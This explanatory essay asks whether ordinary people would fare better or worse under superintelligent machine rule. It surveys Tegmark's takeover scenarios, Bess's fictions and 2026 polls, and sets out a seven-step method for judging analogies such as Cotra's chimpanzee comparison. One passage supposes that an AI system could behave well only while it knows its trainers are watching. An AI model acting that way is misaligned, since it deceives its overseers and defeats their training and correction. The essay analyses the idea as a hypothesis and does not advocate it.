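# Would ordinary people live better or worse under machines smarter than humans? How to judge the analogies

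## The question, and the choices that fix it

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including planning and persuasion. Nobody has ever lived under one, so anyone who wants to say what it would be like has to reason from something better known. People have tried giant corporations, colonial conquerors, aliens, keeping pets, raising children and government by the wise. Some of them end up cheerful and others terrified, partly because they are answering different questions. They imagine different machines, such as a single kindly one that runs the hospitals or a dozen fighting over electricity, and they compare the result with different human lives, such as life in Denmark or life in Chad.

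So a judge of these comparisons has some work to do before looking at any of them.

### The terms

The definition of superintelligence includes planning and persuasion because a system would need both to run a country. It would have to work out what its choices would lead to next year, and get people to go along with them. A program that could only prove theorems, even if it did so better than any mathematician, would be a tool for people to use.

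Machine rule is an arrangement in which AI systems, instead of humans, make the decisions that bind people, such as who pays what tax, who gets an operation, and whom the police arrest. A minister who reads a machine's forecast and then does something else still rules, but one who signs whatever the machine recommends probably doesn't, even if the constitution says the decision is the minister's. Many of the hard cases lie between those two. A system's intelligence doesn't determine whether it rules. A superintelligence that only answers its owner's questions rules nobody, while a crude scoring program that decides welfare claims with no appeal is already a small case of machine rule.

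Ordinary people are those who hold no office, no large fortune and no share in the controlling systems, meaning the median person and everyone below. An average can hide what happens to them. Suppose ten people have 10 units of income each, and a new order gives one of them 1,000 and the other nine 8 each. Mean income rises from 10 to about 107, while the nine ordinary people lose a fifth of theirs.

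### From Butler to the polls of 2026

The English novelist Samuel Butler raised the question in 1872 in *Erewhon*, a satire about an imaginary country whose people have destroyed their machines. His narrator translates the treatise that persuaded them to do so. Its writer argues that machines develop much as species do, and that humans could become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He reports that some people wouldn't mind this. They think machines would look after humans as a farmer looks after livestock, and that humans would be the lesser race but far better off than before. They also think most people would accept any arrangement that brought them better food and clothing at a lower price. The writer finds this horrifying, and the Erewhonians side with him.

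Butler was joking, at least in part, and satire isn't evidence. But the hopeful view holds only as long as people remain profitable to the machines, a condition that later optimists often drop. Its measure of how well people live is food and clothing, and the horrified writer is plainly using a different one.

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the modern version in 1965, in a passage that Nautilus' *The Last Invention of Man* (2017) quotes in full. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to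 keep it under control. Humans stay in charge in Good's happy ending, and he did not address Butler's question of what life would be like if they didn't.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and has large AI models of his own to sell, predicted both halves of the Erewhonian bargain in a July 2026 interview. In The Economist's film of it, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to have lost control in ten. He also predicts an "age of amazing abundance". Fortune (2026) reported from the same interview that he thinks goods and services will be so plentiful by 2036 that money will be irrelevant. On his dates, people would lose control at about the same time as they stopped needing money. Those dates deserve some suspicion, because he spent many years promising self-driving cars by the following year. In The Economist's written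 account, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, he comes across as a man who thinks he is better than most at prediction and doomed to be disbelieved. More importantly, his prediction of abundance leaves open who will get the goods and services, and who or what will distribute them.

The American public is less optimistic. In mid-September 2026 the polling firm Public First asked about 2,100 US adults, for Politico, how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in a report headed *Politico*, 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The party gap was modest, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate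 risk. Of all respondents, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue it.

The interviews began on 13 September, the day after the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, so the week's news may have raised the numbers. But they don't look like an outlier. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said at the end of the month that they were concerned about a threat to human survival. In an AP-NORC survey that the Los Angeles Times covered in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

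None of these pollsters asked whether life under machine rule would be better or worse. A respondent can think extinction is fairly likely but expect people to live very well if it doesn't happen. Another can want humans in control for its own sake, even if that makes life somewhat less comfortable. The closest anyone has come is a question in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), where 45.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person and 34.9% that it will make life worse. Yet the Quinnipiac University Poll found that more people expected harm than good from AI in their day-to-day lives. These two American surveys from the same year got opposite results, and a likely reason is that the Wisconsin question was about science and the average person, while the Quinnipiac question was about the respondent's own daily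 life. If wording can change people's answers about tools they already use, it can change their answers much more about an arrangement nobody has seen.

### Who or what rules

The best-known catalogue of possible arrangements is the set of twelve scenarios in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarizes in a sentence or two each. Six of them don't bear on the question here. Four involve no superintelligence: in Egalitarian Utopia, humans, cyborgs and uploads (minds copied into computers) share everything; in 1984, a human surveillance state bans research into superintelligence; in Reversion, people go back to something like Amish life; and in Self-destruction, humans wipe themselves out by other means first. In two more, the machines replace humanity, brutally in Conquerors and with a graceful exit in Descendants, so eventually there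 are no ordinary people whose lives could be better or worse. In the remaining six, humans live alongside a superintelligence.

All six leave out an arrangement that people often propose, in which the machines advise and humans decide. The historian Michael Bess wrote two short fictions about it in *Wisdom at the Brink* (2018), a draft for a book on dangerous technologies. Both feature the same obedient superintelligent robots, which he calls Synthias.

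The first story, set in 2114, shows life under tutelage. A human party has a monopoly on the robots, and therefore on armed force. Everyone on Earth receives a comfortable monthly income, education and health care are free, and nuclear war has become impossible. Opponents may organise rallies and complain on talk radio, but they may not stand in a real election, and the same president has apparently been in office for thirty years. The narrator, a retired Boeing man who now paints, thinks this arrangement is the best thing that ever happened.

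In the story set in 2119, which Bess calls cooperative coexistence, the robots legally belong to all humankind under the trusteeship of the United Nations. National delegations take turns on the Security Council. Laws, economic policy and military decisions all start as suggestions from the machines. The narrator, Bruce, who hunts for people trying to build a forbidden superintelligence, has sat in on council meetings. He says the humans listen to the machines, debate, and conclude that the suggestion makes sense.

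With Bess's pair added, the forms of rule come to five.

| Form of rule | Scenarios that fit | Position of ordinary people |
|---|---|---|
| One kindly ruler | Benevolent Dictator, Protector God | Strict rules that most people welcome, or hidden help that leaves them feeling in charge |
| One indifferent ruler | Gatekeeper, Zookeeper | Left mostly alone while technology stalls, or kept like zoo animals |
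| Many competing systems | Libertarian Utopia | Safe while everybody honours property rights |
| Machines serving a few humans | Enslaved God, Bess's tutelage | Whatever the controllers choose |
| Machines that only advise | Bess's cooperative coexistence | A share in decisions that machines have drafted |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Zookeeper wants humans around but doesn't care how they feel about it. The last two forms are not, strictly speaking, machine rule, since humans keep the final word. They belong in the table because people argue about them under the same heading, and because the final word can become a formality. Bruce half believes that this has happened. The grumblers in the other story suspect that the ruling party is a façade and that the machines are in charge. An ordinary person might not know which of these forms he was living under, since people in the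 worlds of those two stories have no obvious way to check, and in the Protector God scenario many doubt that the machine exists.

The indifference row covers a wider range of outcomes than any other. The Gatekeeper interferes only enough to stop anyone from building a rival, and a person could live a full life without noticing it. The Conquerors could be just as indifferent to human happiness and regard people as a waste of resources. Bess suggests that a runaway superintelligence might ignore humans as humans ignore their gut bacteria. Being ignored in this way would not make humans safe, since people kill those bacteria by the billion when they take an antibiotic for something else. To judge how people would live under an indifferent ruler, we also need to know what the ruler wants and whether people are in the way.

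The hope with many AI systems is that competition will protect people as it protects customers, who can leave a provider that treats them badly. Bess fears that competition will endanger people instead. A country with five thousand nuclear warheads gains little by going to twenty thousand, so it can eventually stop. He argues that each increase in AI capability brings more power, so he sees no such stopping point and expects rivals to keep racing and neglect safety. Whether those returns ever flatten is an empirical question, and he asserts his answer more than he shows it. Competition also protects only customers who have something to pay with. Libertarian Utopia is based on property rights, and ordinary people by definition have little property.

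If machines serve a few humans, how everyone else lives depends almost entirely on the character of those few. Conn writes that the Enslaved God's wealth can do good or harm depending on who controls it, and Bess agrees. Bess acknowledges the case for pessimism, with Stalin and Hitler as the main examples, but offers two counterexamples. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to seize the world, although Bertrand Russell recommended something close to that. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev's circle firmly controlled the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and gave up that control. The second example is weaker than it looks because, by Bess's own account, those leaders also believed their system was heading for economic and technological decline, and a party whose robots had abolished poverty would not have that reason to step down.

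Most of the Nautilus excerpt is a story Tegmark wrote about this form. A small team of idealists at a company builds a machine called Prometheus and keeps it cut off from the internet. It earns them a million dollars a day on an online marketplace for small tasks, then beats Netflix with animated series, then develops better batteries and solar panels that front companies sell worldwide. Customers get cheaper entertainment and better products, but they don't know that all of it comes from a single source, and the team runs a disinformation campaign to keep them from finding out. Ordinary people are doing well by the standard of what they can buy, but they have no say in what the team does.

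For machines that only advise, the useful test of who rules is what happens when the humans refuse the advice, which they never do in Bess's story. The council rules if it turns down a proposal now and then and nothing terrible follows. But if refusing always turns out to be a serious mistake, the members will learn to stop, and they will lose their power without anyone taking it away.

### Compared with what

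To judge whether people would live better or worse under machine rule, we need a baseline to compare that life with. People commonly use three baselines and switch between them.

Most writers on the subject seem to use today's rich democracies as their baseline, presumably because they live there. That baseline is demanding because people in those countries already have long lives, a working vote and courts that sometimes rule against the government. A new ruler could therefore take away more than it could add.

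The world median, the person in the middle of humanity by income, is a much lower bar for anything money can buy. It better represents ordinary people, since most don't live in rich democracies.

The remaining baseline is the future without such machines. It's the right one for anybody deciding whether to build them, but also the hardest to estimate. Incomes grow and medicine improves without superintelligence, so life under the machines would have to meet a higher standard with each decade. But a future without them can also go badly. Tegmark's scenarios without superintelligence include a police state, a return to pre-technological life and human extinction.

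The choice of baseline can almost entirely decide an argument's conclusion. The retired Boeing man defends the ruling party by saying that the only alternative is chaos, in which some group of sociopaths builds a runaway machine and everyone dies. Almost any government is better than extinction, including some dreadful ones. Bess steps out of the story to imagine how two women, each a hundred years old today, would judge the same regime on the same facts. One, in China, remembers the turmoil of the mid-twentieth century. She knows that her grandchildren can't write what they please, but she is still deeply grateful for the improvement, so the party's paternalism might not sound so bad to her. The other, in Britain or Sweden, has had civil liberties all her life and would call it soft totalitarianism.

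The two women are a thought experiment, and Bess offers no survey showing that real people differ by country in this way. Real people in poor countries do seem to care about the vote, so it would be a mistake to assume that someone at the world median is content to be told what to do. Afrobarometer, a research network, interviewed people in 39 African countries between 2021 and 2023, and about two thirds preferred democracy to any other form of government.

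### Better in what respect

Six measures cover most of what people in this debate care about. Income and health are the easiest to measure, and hopeful forecasts focus on them. Security means safety from violence, war and sudden ruin, including ruin that would follow if the ruler changed its mind. Freedom is the range of things a person can do without anyone stopping her. Some philosophers would add that she must also be free of domination, meaning any power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. A say in decisions is the power to help choose rules and rulers and to get rid of them. Purpose is having something to do that matters to oneself or to others.

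People can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. The subjects of Bess's tutelage do very well on income and health, well on safety from war, tolerably on free speech and very badly on a say in decisions. Bruce also has the income and health, plus a seat near the council table, but he struggles to find purpose. Neither he nor his wife needs a job, but he takes one anyway, and he insists on making his own coffee even though the household robot makes it better. Bess has him say that the hardest problems left in 2119 are about identity, and his wife reply that these are good problems to have. To someone who can't afford a doctor, she is obviously right, but someone who has never had that worry might find Bruce's complaint more serious.

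A judge can add the measures up only by weighting them, and people disagree about the weights. Someone who cares mainly about income and health will find Musk's forecast attractive even with the loss of control in it, while someone who gives absolute priority to having a say in decisions will reject every form of machine rule without making any comparison. Tegmark (2017) kept several of these matters separate in *Superintelligence survey*, where he asked visitors to a website about his book whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control, and what a future civilisation should strive for. Separating the questions was sensible, but the survey can't show what ordinary people want because its 14,866 respondents were self-selected.

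Five forms of rule, three baselines and six measures make ninety versions of "would people live better or worse?". Most arguments cover two or three of them. For a judge who needs a default, the world median today is the fairest single baseline for ordinary people. The judge would report each measure separately and name the form of rule each time. How probable a takeover is, is a separate question from what life under it would be like.

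### The same offer to two people

This example keeps one offer fixed and varies only the person who receives it. An AI government promises every adult and child $30 a day, adjusted for prices in each country, and health care as good as rich countries have now. Nobody gets a vote. The $30 is close to the poverty line that rich countries set for their own citizens.

World Bank figures from 2025 put a little under half of humanity below $8.30 a day at 2021 prices, so the median person has slightly more, around $9. The offer would more than triple her income. For the roughly 800 million people living on less than $3 a day, it would raise income at least tenfold. The median person in one of the larger rich democracies has about $50 to $75 a day. If machines have taken over his work and the guarantee replaces his wage, he loses between 40 and 60 per cent of that. Life expectancy is about 73 years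 worldwide and a little over 80 in rich countries. Medical care alone wouldn't close that gap, but the median person worldwide stands to gain some years from it, while the rich citizen gains none.

At first, only one of them seems to have a vote to lose. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, which grades every country's political system, found that 72% of the world's population lived under autocracy at the end of 2024. A person picked at random from the middle of the world's income distribution therefore probably has no meaningful vote.

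But the 72% includes India, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy and which holds close to 18% of humanity. Without India the share is about 54%. Indian voters took away the ruling party's parliamentary majority in June 2024, so elections there can still weaken a government, whatever their flaws. Many people whom V-Dem counts as living under autocracy have a flawed vote, which they would lose under a government of machines. Even people with no vote have had some prospect of change, because human autocrats die, quarrel or change course. The improvement that Bess's Chinese woman is grateful for came after an autocrat died, and a government of machines need not age.

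Without a vote or an independent court, the $30 is guaranteed only for as long as the ruler chooses to send it. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that the payments stop for good, and that by then the recipient has no other way to earn. Over thirty years, a person who now has $9 would still receive more in total, on average, if the yearly chance of a cut-off were below about one in ten. This calculation favours the machines, because it counts a year without income only as lost money, when such a year kills people. The offer can be a good gamble for the poorer person, but only if the ruler is fairly reliable, which depends on the form of rule and the ruler's motives. It is a bad gamble for the rich citizen, who would lose money even if the payments were perfectly safe.

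Changing the baseline changes her answer too. If her income would have grown by 2% a year without the machines, $9 becomes about $24 after fifty years, and $30 is only about 25% more than that. At 3% she would have had nearly $40 by then. In that case the citizen of a poor country in 2076 would be in the position of the rich citizen today, taking a cut in income and giving up whatever say she had acquired in the meantime.

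## How to test an argument from analogy

Whether an AI government would keep sending the $30 depends on its goals, which people guess at by comparing it with companies, conquerors or pet owners. Philosophers and psychologists have studied when arguments from analogy are sound, and their work provides a fairly practical checklist.

### How the argument is built

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form. Two things, the source case and the target case, are alike in some known ways. The source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they had inhabitants. Earth was his source case, the other planets were his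 target case, and life was the further feature.

The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of such an argument in 1921. The known similarities are the positive analogy and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is everything about the source case that nobody has yet been able to check in the target, and the conclusion is always about one of these unchecked features. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse arranged arguments like Reid's in a table with one column for each case. The rows show what the cases share, and each column shows how the features of a single case are related, for instance whether having a moon has anything to do with having life.

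Counting shared features doesn't work as a test of an analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would expect congruent lines to do so. Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally linked, in the source case, to the feature carried over. She rejected an analogy once people knew that the target lacked something essential to that link. For example, physicists had worked out much of the theory of heat by treating it as a fluid. In Hesse's view, that analogy failed once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

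Psychologists also moved away from counting similarities. In *Analogy*, Dedre Gentner (2025) sums up the research on structure mapping, her theory that people draw analogies by lining up relations between things and largely ignoring what the things look like. An electron looks nothing like a planet, but both go round something bigger. People also prefer matches in which the relations are themselves connected, for example where one causes another. The theory describes human thinking well, but it is an unreliable standard for good thinking. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the warmer Mars was more likely to support life, because the microbes survive in spite of the cold.

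In 2010 the philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two requirements that deal with the Mars problem. The arguer must state the connection that produced the outcome in the source case. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. In geometry the connection can be a proof, but when the question is how a ruler treats people, it is nearly always a cause.

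An analogy can be good even when no known cause links the similarities to the conclusion. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed from them that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of nothing that tied the twelve properties to this one. But Franklin ended his note by asking for the experiment, and nobody can run a comparable experiment for a superintelligent government.

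John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because he thinks the strength of each analogy depends on facts specific to the two cases. He may well be right, so the list below is only a guide to which facts to look for and does not include a score.

### The seven steps

1. **State the conclusion.** Write down exactly what the comparison would establish about the target case. In Keynes's terms, pick one item out of the neutral analogy. "AI is like an alien" has no conclusion yet.
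2. **Check the facts of the source case.** Hesse's causal requirement already excludes sources that nobody understands. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, give an example of what happens otherwise. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, by comparison with Milford Haven in Wales, which had not been running long enough for anyone to know that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude.
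3. **Name what caused the outcome there.** Both Hesse and Bartha ask for this.
4. **Ask whether that cause is present in the target case.** Here the demand is Bartha's, and it is usually the hardest one to meet.
5. **List the disanalogies that touch the cause.** A disanalogy is a difference that bears on the conclusion. Hesse and Bartha both let such a difference sink an argument, however long the list of similarities. Gentner reports that differences of this sort tend to stand out once a person has lined up the two structures, so it helps to do this after naming the cause.
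6. **Collect the whole reference class.** The reference class is the full set of past cases of the same kind, and the share of them with a given outcome is the base rate. The requirement comes from people who make forecasts, and Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, has pressed it on the AI debate.
7. **Grade the result.** It may show that an outcome is possible, that it is plausible enough to take seriously, or how often it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps plausibility apart from probability because an argument can earn a hypothesis a hearing without putting any number on it.

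### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, once compared building advanced AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming and its keeper may do everything right, but the animal is alien underneath and could tear the keeper's face off when it grows up. In 2024 Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been an equally good comparison. He suspected that a retriever would have undermined her point.

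The conclusion drawn from the chimpanzee case is that an AI system that seems friendly during training may turn on people once it is powerful. The facts of the case are sound enough. In 2009 a pet chimpanzee in Connecticut, raised by a family from infancy, mauled a friend of its owner and left her without a face or hands. But retrievers also grow up in human homes, and they very seldom attack people like this.

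So rearing can't explain the difference. A more likely cause is the process that shaped each animal's dispositions before anyone took it home. Chimpanzees evolved to live among other chimpanzees, and nobody has bred them for gentleness, while breeders chose gentle retrievers for many generations. Strength also matters, since an adult chimpanzee can easily overpower a person.

| | Home-reared chimpanzee | Golden retriever | Superintelligent AI |
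|---|---|---|---|
| In human hands from the start | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selected for behaviour people like | No | Yes | Yes, by training |
| Able to overpower its keepers | Yes | Seldom | Yes |
| Able to work out what its keepers are testing for | Barely | Barely | Yes |
| Turns on its keepers | Sometimes | Rarely | Unknown |

The retriever is the better match on selection, as Barnett argues. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it towards behaviour they approve of, which looks much more like breeding than like taking an animal out of a forest. The chimpanzee is the better match on strength. Neither animal fits the fourth row, which bears directly on the cause. A breeder can select for gentleness because a dog doesn't know that somebody is choosing which dogs will have puppies. A system good at planning and persuasion could behave well because it had worked out that its trainers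 were watching, and training would then select for good behaviour under observation. We would need evidence about AI systems, rather than more facts about dogs, to find out whether training really has this effect.

The choice of reference class doesn't clearly support either side. One of Barnett's critics replied that the retriever is the more selective example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species and took a long time over each. But if the class is the species that people seriously tried to domesticate, the success rate is presumably much higher, although failed attempts leave fewer traces than successful ones. Nobody has a principled way to decide which class AI belongs to.

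So the chimpanzee example shows that an animal can be affectionate when young, well treated throughout, and dangerous as an adult. Barnett accepts this but objects to treating it as a reason to think the outcome is likely, and he seems right. The case for thinking it likely has to come from the fourth row of the table, which the chimpanzee example doesn't support.

Cotra herself objected in a similar way to an analogy she found too comforting. Some people see no danger in AI because they think of it as a tool like Google Maps. She answered that programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote the code for it, whereas nobody writes an AI system's behaviour line by line. This difference is relevant because the analogy is comforting precisely because people designed Google Maps to do what it does.

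### Whether anyone can do without analogies

Barnett says people use analogies to explain an unfamiliar concept, to put a picture in somebody's head, or to give an example from a reference class. He thinks the first two uses are generally bad as arguments, and that an example is weak evidence until someone has searched for all the other members of the class, including the inconvenient ones. He would like people to argue mostly from detailed claims about AI itself.

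He also offered what he called a picture of the future. He expects AIs to be created within human society and shaped to fill roles that humans now fill. They will share many human concepts because they will have learned from human data, and they will be everywhere, working with people and befriending hundreds of millions of them. Developers will inspect AIs and select among them, and regulation will tighten as their effects grow. He called this a fairly simple extension of existing trends.

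His critics answered that he had used an unstated analogy of his own. They said that beings who are born into society, learn its language and make friends sound like children, and readers relax because they know how children usually turn out. One critic proposed testing this by opening the same passage with incomprehensible intelligences whose goals nobody can read. The news that they will be numerous, everywhere and offering friendship then becomes sinister. Others added that "extending the trend" is also an analogy, because it assumes that later systems will resemble today's. On this view, every forecast about something that doesn't exist yet depends on an analogy, and it is better to state the analogy so that people can challenge it.

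Barnett replied that he had meant the passage to be evocative and had said so. That is fair, but the critics' general point still holds, though it doesn't make the chimpanzee comparison any stronger. If every forecast contains an analogy, every forecast should go through the seven steps, including those that look like plain extrapolation. The source case in Barnett's picture is today's AI products, which stay agreeable because customers can refuse them and developers can retrain them. Under machine rule, customers and developers might no longer be able to do so. His picture is therefore a reasonable guide to the next few systems, but a much poorer one to the situation that the chimpanzee comparison is about.

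### How well structured comparison works

The best-known experiment on the method is by Green and Armstrong. They described eight real conflicts in a page or two each, disguising those that experts might recognise. The conflicts included a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute, artists occupying a gallery, and two countries quarrelling over a dam. They listed three to six possible outcomes for each conflict. Some experts picked the outcome they expected. Others described as many similar cases as they could think of, listed similarities and differences, rated each case's similarity to the conflict from 0 to 10, and said which of the listed outcomes it most resembled. The researchers then followed a fixed rule and used the outcome of the case the expert had rated most similar as the forecast.

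| Kind of forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, expert named only one case | 38% |
| Structured analogies, expert named two or more | 56% |
| Two or more cases, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The experts' predictions were less accurate when they went against their own analogies. In 22 cases, an expert listed analogies and then predicted something that didn't follow from them. A quarter of those predictions were right, compared with 45% when the researchers applied the rule to the same experts' lists. Experts with more experience of managing conflicts did slightly worse than those with less.

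There are several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the 60% comes from only 23 forecasts. In the nurses' dispute, unaided judgment was more accurate, at 73% to 57%. A method that gets 46% right is still wrong more than half the time. The researchers did not assign experts to methods at random, so those willing to fill in the longer questionnaire may already have been better forecasters. Those who could think of two cases instead of one may also have been better forecasters already.

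One result also seems to count against collecting the whole reference class. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of pooling all the analogies that the experts had listed, accuracy fell to about 40%, lower than when they used only the single closest case. But the experts had listed whatever came to mind, not a complete class. Green and Armstrong also retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows the advantage of a fuller class more clearly. He was on a team writing a school curriculum, and its members expected to need between 18 and 30 months for their proposal to the ministry. He then asked an experienced colleague to recall comparable teams. The colleague said that about 40% of them had given up and none of the rest had finished in under seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

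Later tests also found gains, though smaller ones where the size is known. *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) reports an average improvement in accuracy of 8.4% over unaided judgment for events such as conflicts and epidemics. *Relative performance of judgmental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* (2019) reports that a looser version of the method also improved forecasts for very large construction projects, and that the gain was bigger when people pooled their analogies in teams. Green and Armstrong, however, had found no benefit from working together.

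In all of these experiments, people forecast what other people would do, and the researchers could look up the answer. Nobody can check a forecast about life under a superintelligence that way. The experiments support writing comparisons down and looking for more than one, but they don't show that doing so gives anyone a 60% chance of being right about machine rule.

### Analogies that governments acted on

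How people reason by analogy matters more if analogies shape their decisions than if they only justify them afterward. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) argues that leaders also use analogies to work out what situation they are in and what to do about it. His main evidence is the American decision to intervene in Vietnam in 1965, which he studied through interviews with senior officials and declassified documents. He concludes that three comparisons can explain the American leaders' choices: Korea, where American troops had saved the South from a communist invasion; Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938; and Dien Bien Phu, where the Vietnamese had beaten the French in 1954.

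An official who applied the seven steps to the Korea analogy would have quickly seen that in Korea an army had crossed a border and another army could push it back, while in South Vietnam many of the enemy were guerrillas living among the population. But an official could also have used the steps to dismiss the analogy with Dien Bien Phu, because America was far stronger than France. That difference was real and relevant to why France had lost, but the Americans lost anyway. The test reveals relevant differences, but the person using it still has to decide how much each one matters, and can get that wrong.

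People often make an analogy for a new technology just by choosing a word for it. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a black box, a slave, a judge, electricity, a weapon and a usurper of human decisions. He sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what side effects it has. He argues that such terms influence every stage of policy, from which inventions attract money to how courts read the resulting laws. For example, the US military called the internet "cyberspace" and treated it as another place to fight, alongside land, sea, air and space, which helped lead to a separate Cyber Command.

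The choice of analogy can have legal consequences. A 1996 American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. If courts treat a chatbot as a kind of search engine, the company behind it might share some of that protection, but if they treat the chatbot as producing its own content, the company would be responsible for the falsehoods the chatbot makes up.

A metaphor's effect is limited, though. In a 2011 study that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing more often than people who read about it as a "virus", but a majority of both groups favoured it. Maas also holds that a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for a word that draws attention to something, but not for an argument that ends in a prediction, because the prediction can be false.

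### Where comparisons go wrong

The most common mistake is to choose an analogy because it supports the conclusion one already favors. Green and Armstrong suspect that people on their own find one analogy that supports their forecast and stop looking. Barnett has noticed the same mistake in how people respond to him. In circles worried about AI, he says, he gets much more pushback for comparing AI to domesticated animals than he thinks he would for comparing it to aliens, which nobody has ever observed. Anyone who offers an analogy can partly correct for this by also giving the best analogy for the other side and explaining why it fits less well.

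A related fault is to switch reference classes halfway through. Suppose someone argues that people have always feared new technology and that it has usually turned out fine. When someone objects that AI makes plans and a telephone doesn't, he switches to domesticated animals. When someone objects that no dog is smarter than its owner, he switches to well-run companies. Each class may be defensible, but he chose them for their outcomes, so together they support his conclusion much less than they seem to. It helps to choose the class before looking at how its members turned out. If several classes are defensible, it is more honest to work out the answer for each and report the range of answers.

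Fiction fails at the second step because the author makes up the facts of the source case. Even a hundred films about murderous robots are no evidence of how often robots murder. Yet stories are among the first things people think of. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation lists Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and the television series *Black Mirror* among the stories people still bring up when they talk about AI. An experiment that Gentner describes suggests why. Researchers gave people situations with the same underlying structure as films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and asked them to make a persuasive case using an analogy. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when only the structure matched. A talking robot will therefore remind people of a film about robots, but probably not of a benefits office that cuts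 people off by formula, even if the office is closer in structure to machine rule.

Stories can still be useful, even though they aren't evidence of which future is more likely. Michael Bess's two invented futures make it easier to notice that someone might be well off and have no say, and a reader can learn from them whether she cares more about being well off or having a say.

### "AI is different"

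Some people reject every precedent at once because no earlier technology could think. They accept that electricity, the internet and earlier machines didn't take power from humanity, but consider this irrelevant. A critic objected in 2026 that nothing could ever count against this position. The critic argued that believers can answer any base rate by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would fall outside the class, and any obstacle by saying that enough intelligence would find a way round it. Since nobody has specified the future system, they can also say it differs from any precedent in whatever respect the argument needs. They can dismiss the behaviour of present AI systems too, because their claim is about later ones.

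The critic also noted that historians have full archives and still disagree about what ended slavery, and that economists can't agree on how much the internet added to GDP. If people explain the past this poorly with the facts available, the critic argued, they should expect to do worse when they deduce the effects of something unprecedented from the concept of intelligence.

The reply is that history can't answer some questions. Television did not take over all intellectual work, but nobody ever had an account of how it could. There is at least such an account for AI, so counting past inventions that didn't do it proves little. When no past case involves the same mechanism, we may only be able to reason about the mechanism itself.

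Both sides have a point, because "AI is different" can be a blanket statement or a claim about a particular cause. The blanket statement can't be tested, and it would rule out the frightening precedents along with the comforting ones, so someone who uses it to dismiss the comparison with electricity can't then compare us to chimpanzees. A claim about a particular cause can be examined like any other disanalogy. Suppose someone says that companies have had to treat people tolerably because they needed workers and customers, and that a superintelligence would need neither. Historians can check whether that need is what restrained companies, and engineers can say something about whether machines would still have it.

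## Corporations as a model of superior intelligences

Several writers think that large companies are already superhuman artificial agents, and that people have lived among them for generations. If they are right, the long history of companies is evidence about the question that Butler could only joke about.

### The slow machines

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross called companies "very old, very slow" AIs and dated their arrival to somewhere between 1553 and 1844. Until 1844, founders of a company in Britain needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament. That year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee, as a legal person separate from its owners. Stross says a company has goals, acts on them, and can replace anyone who works for it, including the chief executive.

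He argues that whatever a company sells, it has a second goal of bringing in revenue, because otherwise it goes bankrupt or a bigger company buys it. He compares this to the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only aim is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them. His main example is the car. He concedes that carmakers alone don't fit the comparison well. But together, carmakers, oil companies, road builders and insurers have secured laws and town plans that suit cars, and about 1.25 million people die on the roads each year.

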